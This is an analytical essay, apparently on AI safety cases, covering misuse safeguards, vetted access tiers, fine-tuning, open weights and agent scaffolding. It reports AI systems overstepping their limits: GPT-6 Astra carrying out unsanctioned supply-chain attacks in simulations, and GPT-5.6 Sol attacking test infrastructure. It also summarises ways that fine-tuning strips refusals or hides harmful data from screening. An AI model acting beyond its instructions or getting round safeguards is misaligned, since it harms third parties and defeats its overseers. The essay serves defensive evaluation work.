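Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, and Q is the number they would get answered per day without safeguards. Getting r answers therefore takes r/Q days of useful work, plus E(r), the additional time spent evading safeguards. Under the equation, an attacker who has spent this total time is exactly as likely to succeed as someone who spent r/Q days with an unprotected assistant.

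Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none. They use capability tests to estimate p_pre and Q, and E comes from the red team's results. Clymer and colleagues treat E as a random quantity because some attackers will be luckier or more skilled than others, but a single figure is enough to illustrate the calculation.

If the developer removes every safeguard, E(r) falls to zero and the last equation becomes p_post(r/Q) = p_pre(r/Q), so the risk returns to that of the pre-mitigation assistant. A developer that has already tested that version properly doesn't need another red-team exercise to estimate this risk. Partial relaxation is harder to assess because the developer needs a new estimate of E.

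The paper's formula for R(none) uses p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a slip, because the definitions assign p_none to the world without the assistant. With p_pre, U would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unprotected one. Since safeguards only add delay in this calculation, U could never be above zero, and even an assistant with almost useless filters would pass. Anyone copying the formula should correct it.

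### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each spends 180 days on it. Without the assistant, 0.1% of attempts succeed. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 0.3% after 60 days of useful work and 1.5% after 150 days. We leave out D and count expected successes. The developer's limit is an uplift of 0.1 successes a year.

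Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.1%, or 0.02 a year. If evading the safeguards takes 120 of the 180 days, attackers have 60 effective days left. The expected number rises to 20 × 0.3%, or 0.06, so the uplift is 0.04 and the assistant passes. If the developer then relaxes a filter and evasion takes only 30 days, attackers have 150 effective days. The expected number of successes is then 0.30 and the uplift is 0.28, nearly three times the limit.

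Evasion time fell by three quarters, while uplift rose sevenfold. If the chance of success rises linearly between the two known points, uplift reaches 0.1 when evasion takes about 98 days. The developer can therefore let evasion time fall by only about 22 days from the original 120.

A red team would normally measure the time needed for each answer, so we restate the example in those terms. Suppose an unhindered attacker gets through two requests a day. At first, evasion adds a day to each answer. The attacker spends half of that day finding a prompt that works and the other half replacing banned accounts (one ban for every six answers, with three days to get a new account). The table extends the straight line to 180 days.

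| Safeguards | Evasion time per answer | Answers in 180 days | Effective days | Chance of success | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in place | 1 day | 120 | 60 | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| Identity checks dropped | About 0.5 days | 180 | 90 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| Filter relaxed | 0.1 days | 300 | 150 | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| No safeguards | None | 360 | 180 | 1.9% | 0.36 |

In the second row, a banned attacker can open a new account within minutes, so bans cause almost no delay. Uplift exceeds the limit even though the filters work as well as before. In the third row, the relaxed filter also flags fewer requests and so leads to fewer bans, which is partly why evasion becomes so easy.

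The same method can turn a filter's error rate into a rough estimate of risk. If the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 4% to 8%, an attacker needs half as many tries per answer on average. If every try takes the same time and evasion involves no other work, the time spent on evasion falls from 1 day to 0.5 days per answer, and uplift again reaches 0.12. In practice, uplift could rise further because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it.

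### Weak assumptions

Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed. The calculation would miss a faster attack, and the paper concedes that this kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests could cause serious harm.
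- The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year. A public release might encourage people who would never have tried otherwise. In the example, 50 attempts instead of 20 would raise uplift to 0.13 with every safeguard in place (50 × 0.3%, minus the original 0.02).
- Attempts are independent of one another. In reality, one person can publish a jailbreak that saves everyone else time.
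- The assistant affects risk only through the time that attackers need. It might also help them do more damage when they succeed, which would increase D.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers may look elsewhere for whatever the filter blocks, so it may delay them less than the red team's results suggest.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more, which stops being true if they automate their work.

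The fifth assumption can also make uplift negative. Someone who spent all 180 days trying to get past the filters would have no effective days, and the calculation could give them a lower chance of success than a person with no assistant. A real attacker could give up on the assistant and continue without it, so a cautious author would keep p_post at or above p_none.

The value of E is often the weakest input, because red-team exercises are short compared with the delays an argument may need. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The testers did not get a complete working attack from the model alone, although they obtained one in four sessions with help from a second model. This is useful evidence, but 74 hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, so the developer would have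 to extrapolate to conclude that evasion takes 120 days. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to continue after launch, for months if necessary.

### Relaxing a filter for everyone

Developers relax filters mostly because the filters block legitimate work. The research organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's biology safeguards and found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI, the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%. A biologist would therefore have met about five times as many mistaken refusals, so customers' complaints about this are reasonable.

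Anthropic relaxed one of its cybersecurity filters when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Any user can now ask the model to look for security flaws in source code, a request that Fable 5's filters blocked more often. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which don't include the readable code. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while people who work from the compiled program are more often attackers.

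Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently reacted to its tests of hacking ability and most interfaces send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead. But this reasoning covers only flagged requests. Fable 5.1 itself answers permitted requests to search source code, so a safety case needs separate support for those requests.

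Anthropic tested whether its models could find flaws in open-source software and turn them into attacks. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Claude Opus 5, which was already public and already allowed searches of source code. The relaxed filter therefore probably gives attackers little help in finding flaws beyond what they could already get from Opus 5. In the uplift model, the risk from Opus 5 is already part of R(none).

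The two models differ much more at the next step. The newer model took full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so in 4 trials. The argument for relaxing the filter therefore depends on whether the classifiers can allow the search for a flaw and still block an attack that exploits it. The security company Gray Swan tested this with an automated attacker. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic permits, but not to produce a working attack. These tests used single files with a known vulnerability, so they are better evidence for simple cases than for large, unfamiliar programs.

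### Exemptions for vetted users

A developer can also keep the filter for the public and relax it for people it has checked. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved life sciences work and, according to Anthropic's launch plans, will soon have them for approved cybersecurity work. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported at launch that only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1.

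Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for people to review. All its Enterprise customers can use it without passing the same vetting, but the product limits what they can do with the model. A safety case for these weights therefore has to cover at least three access routes, each with a different reason to think misuse is unlikely.

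OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that a small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also gives accounts it considers risky a version that refuses more requests than usual.

OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that attackers could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the vetted tier. For security testing that imitates an attacker, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The red-team evidence for the public product is therefore almost useless for assessing the vetted tier on these tasks.

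Vetting can replace a filter in a safety argument, but it supports a different claim. A filter makes misuse slow for everyone, while vetting leaves it easy for people with access and is supposed to keep attackers out of that group. In the uplift model, a filter increases E, and vetting reduces the number of attempts with E close to zero.

We can use the invented numbers again to see how well vetting has to work. With all safeguards in place, uplift was 0.04. An attacker who got into the vetted group and faced no safeguards would have a 1.9% chance of success instead of 0.3%, which adds 0.016 to the expected number of successes. If 3 of the 20 attackers got in, uplift would be 0.088. With 4 it would be 0.104, above the limit. Vetting would have to keep out at least 17 of the 20, and an attacker using a stolen account would count as having got in.

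Even this calculation is too optimistic for a real programme because it covers novices, while vetted groups consist largely of professionals, who may be much more likely to succeed if they turn to misuse. The safety case therefore needs a separate analysis of skilled insiders and of people who take over their accounts. OpenAI's list of threats to Astra includes compromised accounts of trusted users and work outside the approved scope.

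Most of the published evidence about these programmes describes procedures. OpenAI checks the identity of individuals and the credentials of organisations, requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and restricts access in high-risk countries. It also says that its programmes for vetted users "do not remove monitoring", and a filter remains in place. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of arbitrary cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI can therefore base its argument for this tier on vetting, monitoring and a narrower filter.

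Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with safeguards off and says the results reflect what approved cybersecurity users will have. If so, filters would do little to slow those users, and Anthropic's safety case for cybersecurity would depend more on vetting them well and noticing misuse quickly.

In describing these programmes, neither company reports how often attackers who apply get in, which is the most important figure for the calculation. A developer could estimate it as Clymer and colleagues estimate the cost of bans, by hiring a separate red team to test the application process and asking experts to allow for illegal methods that the team cannot try. It could also record how many trusted accounts outsiders take over, and how long staff take to notice and close them. Without such figures, the claim that vetting keeps attackers out rests on judgement. That may be reasonable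 for 50 well-known companies, but less so as the programme grows.

### What a test with the classifiers off shows

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

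How far a test result applies to the public product depends on which safeguards were running during the test. Evaluators sometimes switch off classifiers to study the model itself. OpenAI reports that AISI disabled them in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol "to measure underlying capability". If the classifiers had stayed on and stopped every run early, the evaluators would have learned that the classifiers worked, but little about what the model could do without them.

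If a model carries out unsanctioned attacks in a test with the classifiers off, that is evidence against any claim that it can be trusted to stay within its instructions without outside controls. The attacks also show what might happen if the developer removed the classifiers, or if a customer reached the model by a route that lacked them.

The simulation results do not show how often the public version of Astra would attempt the same attacks. That version has classifiers and a monitor that can pause a conversation when the model appears to exceed its instructions. These safeguards might stop most such attacks or only a few. Repeating the simulation with the production safeguards on would help settle this. AISI made a similar distinction in August, after agents in another of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute stressed that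 the configurations it had tested were not commercially available.

OpenAI got the opposite result in its own testing. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's and AISI's results may both be accurate, since the settings were different. Socket cautions that good behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment, and it appears not to have respected them in AISI's simulation. A developer that wanted to remove a classifier because the model now behaves well would need evidence from many more settings than these.

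AISI's result matters most for the vetted tiers. Checking a customer's identity reduces the risk that the customer will misuse the model, but has no effect on what the model does without being asked. An honest security company with relaxed classifiers may have less protection against such actions than an anonymous member of the public. Before relaxing safeguards for vetted customers, the developer should run the same kind of simulation with exactly the safeguards those customers will have.

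## When customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights

A vetted customer with relaxed filters still uses the model that the developer tested. If the developer offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights, other people can change the model. With hosted fine-tuning, customers train their own versions on the developer's servers, so the developer keeps its filters, its logs and the power to withdraw a version. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot filter or log the use of downloaded copies, and it cannot withdraw them.

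### Hosted fine-tuning

A customer fine-tunes a hosted model by uploading sample requests and answers. The developer trains a private version of the model on these samples, using its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the API. The developer can screen the samples, test the new version before switching it on, run classifiers on its conversations, and delete it if something goes wrong.

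Refusals are the safeguard that customers can remove most easily. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would comply fully with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes. Some earlier attacks also made the model's answers worse, which gave developers a little accidental protection, but these models still gave detailed, high-quality answers.

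Screening the samples helps only if the screen can recognise harmful ones. Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had used harmless-looking samples to teach GPT-4 a code, then used the code for harmful requests and answers. The fine-tuned model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Checks of the training data, safety tests and classifiers all failed to detect the attack. In 2025, Davies and colleagues hid information in the wording of harmless answers, so that no single sample or conversation looked suspicious. This method got OpenAI's service to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. Answering such questions is much less than giving step-by-step help with an attack, but the result shows that a developer cannot rely on checking each message separately.

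Customers can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this with small changes that standard tests often missed. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of insecure code. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers expressed hostile or otherwise misaligned views. The original model gave no such answers. A customer with a flawed dataset could therefore invalidate a claim about the model's general behaviour without trying to misuse it.

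If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the remaining safeguards have to catch more harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests, and classifiers miss 20% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests. If a customer trains the refusals away, the figure rises to 20%, even though the classifiers work as well as before. It could rise further if the new version writes in a style or code that the classifiers weren't trained on.

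A developer should test its classifiers on a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and give the red team the same fine-tuning service that customers will have. Before launch, it can train several versions on deliberately harmful data and several others on ordinary customer data. After launch, it can run a short set of tests on every new version and keep the version offline if its refusal rate is below a stated minimum.

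Account bans may even become more effective, because an attacker who loses an account also loses the fine-tuned model and has to get the training samples past the screen again. This holds only if the developer compares uploads across accounts. Otherwise, the same file would pass again from a new account.

### What open weights remove

When the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the same training privately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can release filters with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off. Mistral AI has published a separate safety classifier called Shieldstral. An operator writes a policy as a plain-language question, and Shieldstral returns a score for each text or image. This could help a hospital or bank run an open model responsibly, but an attacker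 would run the model without it.

The table follows the safeguards template by Clymer and colleagues and shows what would be left of each claim.

| Claim | With hosted fine-tuning | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| C1: only one pathway to harm matters | Needs new tests, because training can add skills in other fields | Needs tests of any training an attacker could afford, including methods that a hosted service would not offer |
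| C2.2.1.3: tested safeguards stand in for deployed ones | Holds for the classifiers if they pass tests on a version without refusals | Holds only for the developer's own service |
| C2.2.1.4: the red team matches attackers | Holds once the red team has used the fine-tuning service | Holds only if the red team could retrain the weights with comparable data, skill and money |
| C2.2.1.5: test behaviour is representative | Holds only for versions the developer has tested | Holds only for unmodified copies |
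| C2.2.2: bans cost attackers time | Holds, and bans may cost more time than before | Fails for anyone running a private copy |
| C3: safeguards stay in place | Holds for filters and monitoring, but not for refusals | Fails |

Publishing the weights also removes the developer's ability to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

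The developer of a hosted model can partly justify a launch by promising to keep testing and to fix what it finds. If the developer releases the weights, it can still use later tests to warn the public and inform the next release. But those tests cannot protect anyone from the copies already in use, so the safety evidence has to be good enough on the day the weights are published.

Open weights have safety benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But the people who modify an open model may be many steps away from its developer, often in other countries. Someone along the way could add a hidden flaw, and it may be hard to tell who did it. A safety case for the original weights therefore does not cover a modified version that a company downloads from someone else.

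### Safeguards that survive retraining

One way researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights themselves is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that fine-tuning has little hidden knowledge to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats, which they had filtered out. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Protections added after training were more than ten times weaker by this measure.

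Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the rule of thumb used earlier. A single modern data-centre chip performing 400 trillion operations a second could do that in about nine hours, so the cost of computing would stop almost nobody. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text is harder, and that difficulty probably provides most of the protection against novices. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a web search might restore some of what the filter had removed.

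Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. They conclude that filtering works better for whole areas of science or engineering than for narrow topics or behaviors such as refusing. Its success may also depend on the details, since OpenAI researchers found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. It is unclear how well filtering could work in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

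Another approach is to train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge or to resist later changes. Özcan and colleagues describe several such methods as promising but early. One, Tampering Attack Resistance, aims to keep safeguards working through further training. But Che and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for making a model forget.

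Even a strong method of protecting safeguards against fine-tuning would only make an attack more expensive. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. With open weights, one person can do this and upload the result for everyone else. If removing the protection cost $100,000, the template's novices, who have less than $30,000, could not afford it, but a single well-funded group could remove it and share the modified model with them. The safety case would then need evidence that nobody with that much money would want to remove the protection and share the result.

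### The argument an open release needs

Since no safeguard reliably survives this access, the developer usually needs an inability argument about the most dangerous version an attacker could realistically make. The best-known example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., August 2025).

OpenAI researchers used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the resulting models with other companies' open models and OpenAI's closed models.

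The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models then available, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study addresses the elicitation claims in the inability template by Goemans and colleagues. The evaluators worked for the company that built the model, and few attackers would have better training methods or more computing power, though some might have better data.

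The study's other weakness is time. It estimated what people could do with gpt-oss in 2025, while the downloaded copies will work for as long as anyone keeps them. This is why Goemans and colleagues want more foresight when a developer plans an open release. We can write the condition like this:

s + a + g × y < L

Here s is the score of the version fine-tuned for harm, a is how much a better attacker could add to that score, g is the expected yearly gain from new tools and techniques, y is the number of years, and L is the score at which the model becomes too dangerous.

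Suppose that s is 40, a is 5, g is 6 and L is 60. For a hosted model whose safety case lasts one year, s + a + g is 51, which leaves 9 points to spare. When the year ends, the developer can test again, and restrict or withdraw the model if the margin has gone. If the weights were published, the total would reach 60 after two and a half years, and nobody could withdraw them. To justify publication, the developer would need a lower initial score or evidence that society will be better protected by then. Such evidence is easier to imagine for attacks on software, which people can patch, than for biological weapons.

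The gain will probably vary from year to year, and a developer cannot measure it far in advance. A cautious author would use a high value for g and state how many years the margin is meant to last. If the downloaded copies are likely to outlast that period, the author should explain why the risk will be acceptable afterwards.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Developers often answer that better models will be public by then anyway. They argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models, books and search engines. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was not sufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models. They wanted misuse studies to compare an open model with the alternatives instead of just showing that someone could misuse it.

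Comparing a new open model with those already available is reasonable, because if an attacker could download an equally capable model yesterday, publishing another one today may change little. The uplift calculation uses the same kind of comparison, subtracting the risk that exists without the assistant. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models, and also pointed out that gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 after malicious training.

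Under a marginal-risk rule, every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the limit is again 60, the best open model scores 40, and developers consider a gain of 3 points negligible. Seven successive releases could each pass this test, yet the last would score 61 and exceed the limit. The rule therefore also needs an absolute limit, or at least a fixed baseline.

A similar problem arises if developers take into account rivals' releases that have not happened yet. In the earlier example, an assistant with no safeguards added 0.36 successful attacks a year. If a comparable open model would appear six months later anyway, publishing the weights now adds only about 0.18 attacks in total. But the other developer could justify its own release the same way, with each treating the other's release as inevitable. A safety case should give little weight to a rival's release until the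 weights are available.

Özcan and colleagues describe how uneven decisions by different companies create such baselines. In 2025, Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high chemical, biological and nuclear risk. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about, so the results don't establish that R1 was equally risky. The example does illustrate why one company's caution may have little effect if another publishes a similar model.

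Capability scores also leave out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker. A new model might be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better in a particular language. The scores don't show how much defenders gain from access either, and some defenders cannot get it elsewhere. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore compare what attackers and defenders could do with each model.

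Widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not happened, as supporters of open release can point out. Özcan and colleagues accept this but warn against treating it as evidence of safety, because capabilities are improving quickly. The absence of catastrophe is reasonable evidence about the models people have been using for years, but much weaker evidence about a model that can do something new.

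### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose making a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain openly available. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download it, as some medical databases do with their data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can work with the model without having its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. National AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests.

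The tiers are useful for a safety case because each has different safeguards. In a sandbox, the developer can keep monitoring and can shut off access. With verified downloads, the developer has to trust every recipient's staff and computer security. If each of 20 laboratories had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. With 200 laboratories, it would be about 87%. Verification could still prevent casual misuse, but a large programme would need almost the same evidence that the model is unable to cause harm as a public release would.

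Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these programmes take money and staff to run. Their proposal also needs developers in different countries to accept similar thresholds, or the most permissive developer will set the baseline for everyone. Its main advantage is that it gives developers an option other than publishing the weights or keeping them entirely to themselves.

Casper and colleagues also see staged deployment as a way to discover unexpected uses before a full release and change the plan if necessary. Staging helps only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns. A developer that has promised to publish the weights on a fixed date may be tempted to leave any problems it finds until after the release, when it can no longer fix them.

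### Mistral Large 4

Mistral used a staged release for Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported on 6 October 2026 that the company would monitor use of the preview API and automatically block malicious requests, especially those related to hacking. Mistral also planned a private API for trusted security companies and government bodies. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported that these testers would get a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October.

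Mistral published the weights two days later. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral had said the release would depend on completing security tests as well as on the date. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral had improved the model after testing with governments and companies.

The weights that people downloaded differed slightly from the model in the preview. The Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning, which it said improved the model's coding and defensive security skills. On the Cyber Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare security skills, the preview scored 50 and the released model 51. But a small change in an average can hide a larger gain on one dangerous task, so a safety case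 would need to repeat at least the tests that the preview passed by the smallest margins.

The change in access was much larger. If Mistral had written a safeguards argument for the preview, it could have relied on monitoring and automatic blocking. That argument would still hold for Mistral's own API, but not for downloaded copies. Mistral warned that the API's safeguards do not automatically come with the weights, and that organisations running the model need their own.

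A model can still refuse harmful requests after a customer downloads its weights. Mistral reports an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and says this is the highest of any open model. At that rate, about one harmful request in 29 gets through. The figure is the company's own and describes the model before any retraining, which the licence allows and an attacker would have good reason to do.

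The model is also meant to help with security work that closed models refuse. ITPro reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues, with some justification, that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. But an attacker may need the same proof and can claim to be a defender. The high refusal rate is therefore little reassurance about harmful requests that look like ordinary security work.

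A marginal-risk argument for Large 4 would have some support. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights were already public, at 56 on the Cyber Index, six points above the Large 4 preview. But the preview beat MiMo by 82% to 79% on one part of the index, CyberGym-E2E-AA. That lead is small, but it is in Large 4's strongest skill, so the overall score alone would not show that Large 4 adds little risk.

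The same table shows why the baseline should not use scores affected by refusals. Astra scored 0% on this test and Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both declined some tasks, so these scores show what an attacker might get from the hosted versions without a jailbreak, not what the models can do. A safety case should give figures for both and label them clearly.

Hardware might limit misuse of Large 4 for a while, although attackers can rent it. The examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, news.at reports. If each cost $4 an hour to rent, the technical non-expert in the inability template, who has $1,000, could run the model for about 31 hours. Mistral requires a separate licence from anyone who sells access to Large 4 as a service. It could use those licences to require filters, although someone already planning a crime might ignore the licence.

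The specialised variant for selected partners is better at tasks such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Arab 48 reports that these partners are vetted and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to examine. These conditions reduce risk only if outsiders cannot make a similar model from the public weights. Mistral could check this by fine-tuning the public model on security data and comparing the result with the restricted variant.

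Arab 48 reports that Mistral acknowledges in its risk assessment that the model could help some users carry out real cyberattacks, and that the company is adjusting its safeguards. Mistral offered less in 2025, when Özcan and colleagues found that it had published only a framework for screening inputs, without further capability testing. It is unclear whether Mistral revised an earlier assessment when it moved from the preview to open weights, or whether it tested a version fine-tuned for harm. Adjusted safeguards can protect Mistral's API, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

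It is also unclear which legal duties apply. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not include Large 4's classification under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb it would cross that threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens. Developers have trained some recent models on more tokens than this and others on fewer, so Large 4 could be above or below the threshold.

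Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that once a model is released, "it’s impossible to contain access". He considers this an advantage because no company or government can cut users off.

### Stolen weights

Theft can turn a hosted model into an open one without the developer choosing to release it. The thief might publish the weights or keep them for a small group. Publication gives more people access, but a state that keeps a stolen model secret may be more skilled than any of them, and the developer may never learn how the state uses it. A safeguards case should therefore cover both how likely theft is and how much harm could follow.

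Even a fairly low yearly risk of weight theft matters. In the uplift example, the model added 0.04 successful attacks a year with all safeguards in place and 0.36 with none, and the limit was 0.1. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the weights, the chance of this happening within five years is about 23%. The expected uplift would then be about 0.11 a year, slightly above the limit, even though the filters on the hosted service still worked perfectly. The company could reduce this risk by deleting old weights it no longer needs, but not by promising to improve the filters.

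After confirming that its weights were stolen, the developer can warn the authorities and look for published copies, but it should assess the remaining risk as if the weights were public. Taking its own service offline would not disable the stolen copy and might deprive defenders of a useful model.

### Models that keep learning

A model's weights could also change while people use it, which researchers call continual learning. With a fine-tuning service, a customer submits a training job, and the developer can test the result before deploying it. If a model learns from every conversation, the developer has no such chance to test each change first. Thousands of small updates could gradually weaken the model's refusals or add a skill without anyone deciding to release a new version.

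A limit on training compute would be slow to catch this. If nightly updates each used 0.001% of the pre-training compute, they would take almost three years to reach the 1% limit in the earlier worked example. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 samples to change GPT-4o's behaviour, so a dangerous change could come much sooner.

The developer can create a decision point by letting a separate copy of the model learn. The developer would test that copy every week against the safety case's original figures and deploy it only if it passed. It should also keep the last approved version so it can go back if a problem appears later. If each customer's copy learns separately, the developer will need automatic tests for all of them, because a good result for one copy gives little information about another that has learned from different people.

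## When the model gains tools, network access or autonomy

A developer can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, by changing the software around it. Better scaffolding, which gives a model memory, tools and repeated steps, can make it more capable. An inability argument may then fail because the evaluators' scores understate what the model can now do. Tools and permissions also let the model's output take effect without a person acting on it. For example, a chat model can only write a command to delete a database, but an agent connected to the database can run it. This creates routes to harm that the original threat model may have left out, and it can undermine a safeguards argument as easily as an inability argument.

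A single product update often adds both new scaffolding and new permissions. The scaffolding calls for new capability tests, while the permissions call for reassessing what the model could do by itself and checking that the safeguards meant to contain it work.

### How much scaffolding changes a score

Changing a model's harness, the scaffolding that connects it to a test, can greatly change its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

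The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
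| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with the most reasoning in the standard harness. The adapter also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from $26,098 to $17,332, so evaluators cannot assume that only a rich attacker could improve on their result.

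Suppose evaluators had started with the standard harness at low effort and recorded 17.5%. Raising the effort to the maximum would have brought the score to 62.7%, and they might reasonably have thought this was near the model's limit. The score would still have been 36 points short, mainly because the model was losing track of its own earlier work. Trying harder with one elicitation method is therefore weak evidence that no other method would do better.

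OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

We cannot infer from these results how dangerous Astra is. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also reward a player for remembering what earlier moves revealed, so memory probably helps more in these games than in many other tasks. The adapter might not help a model answer a single chemistry question, but it might greatly help an agent that needs hundreds of steps to get into a company's network.

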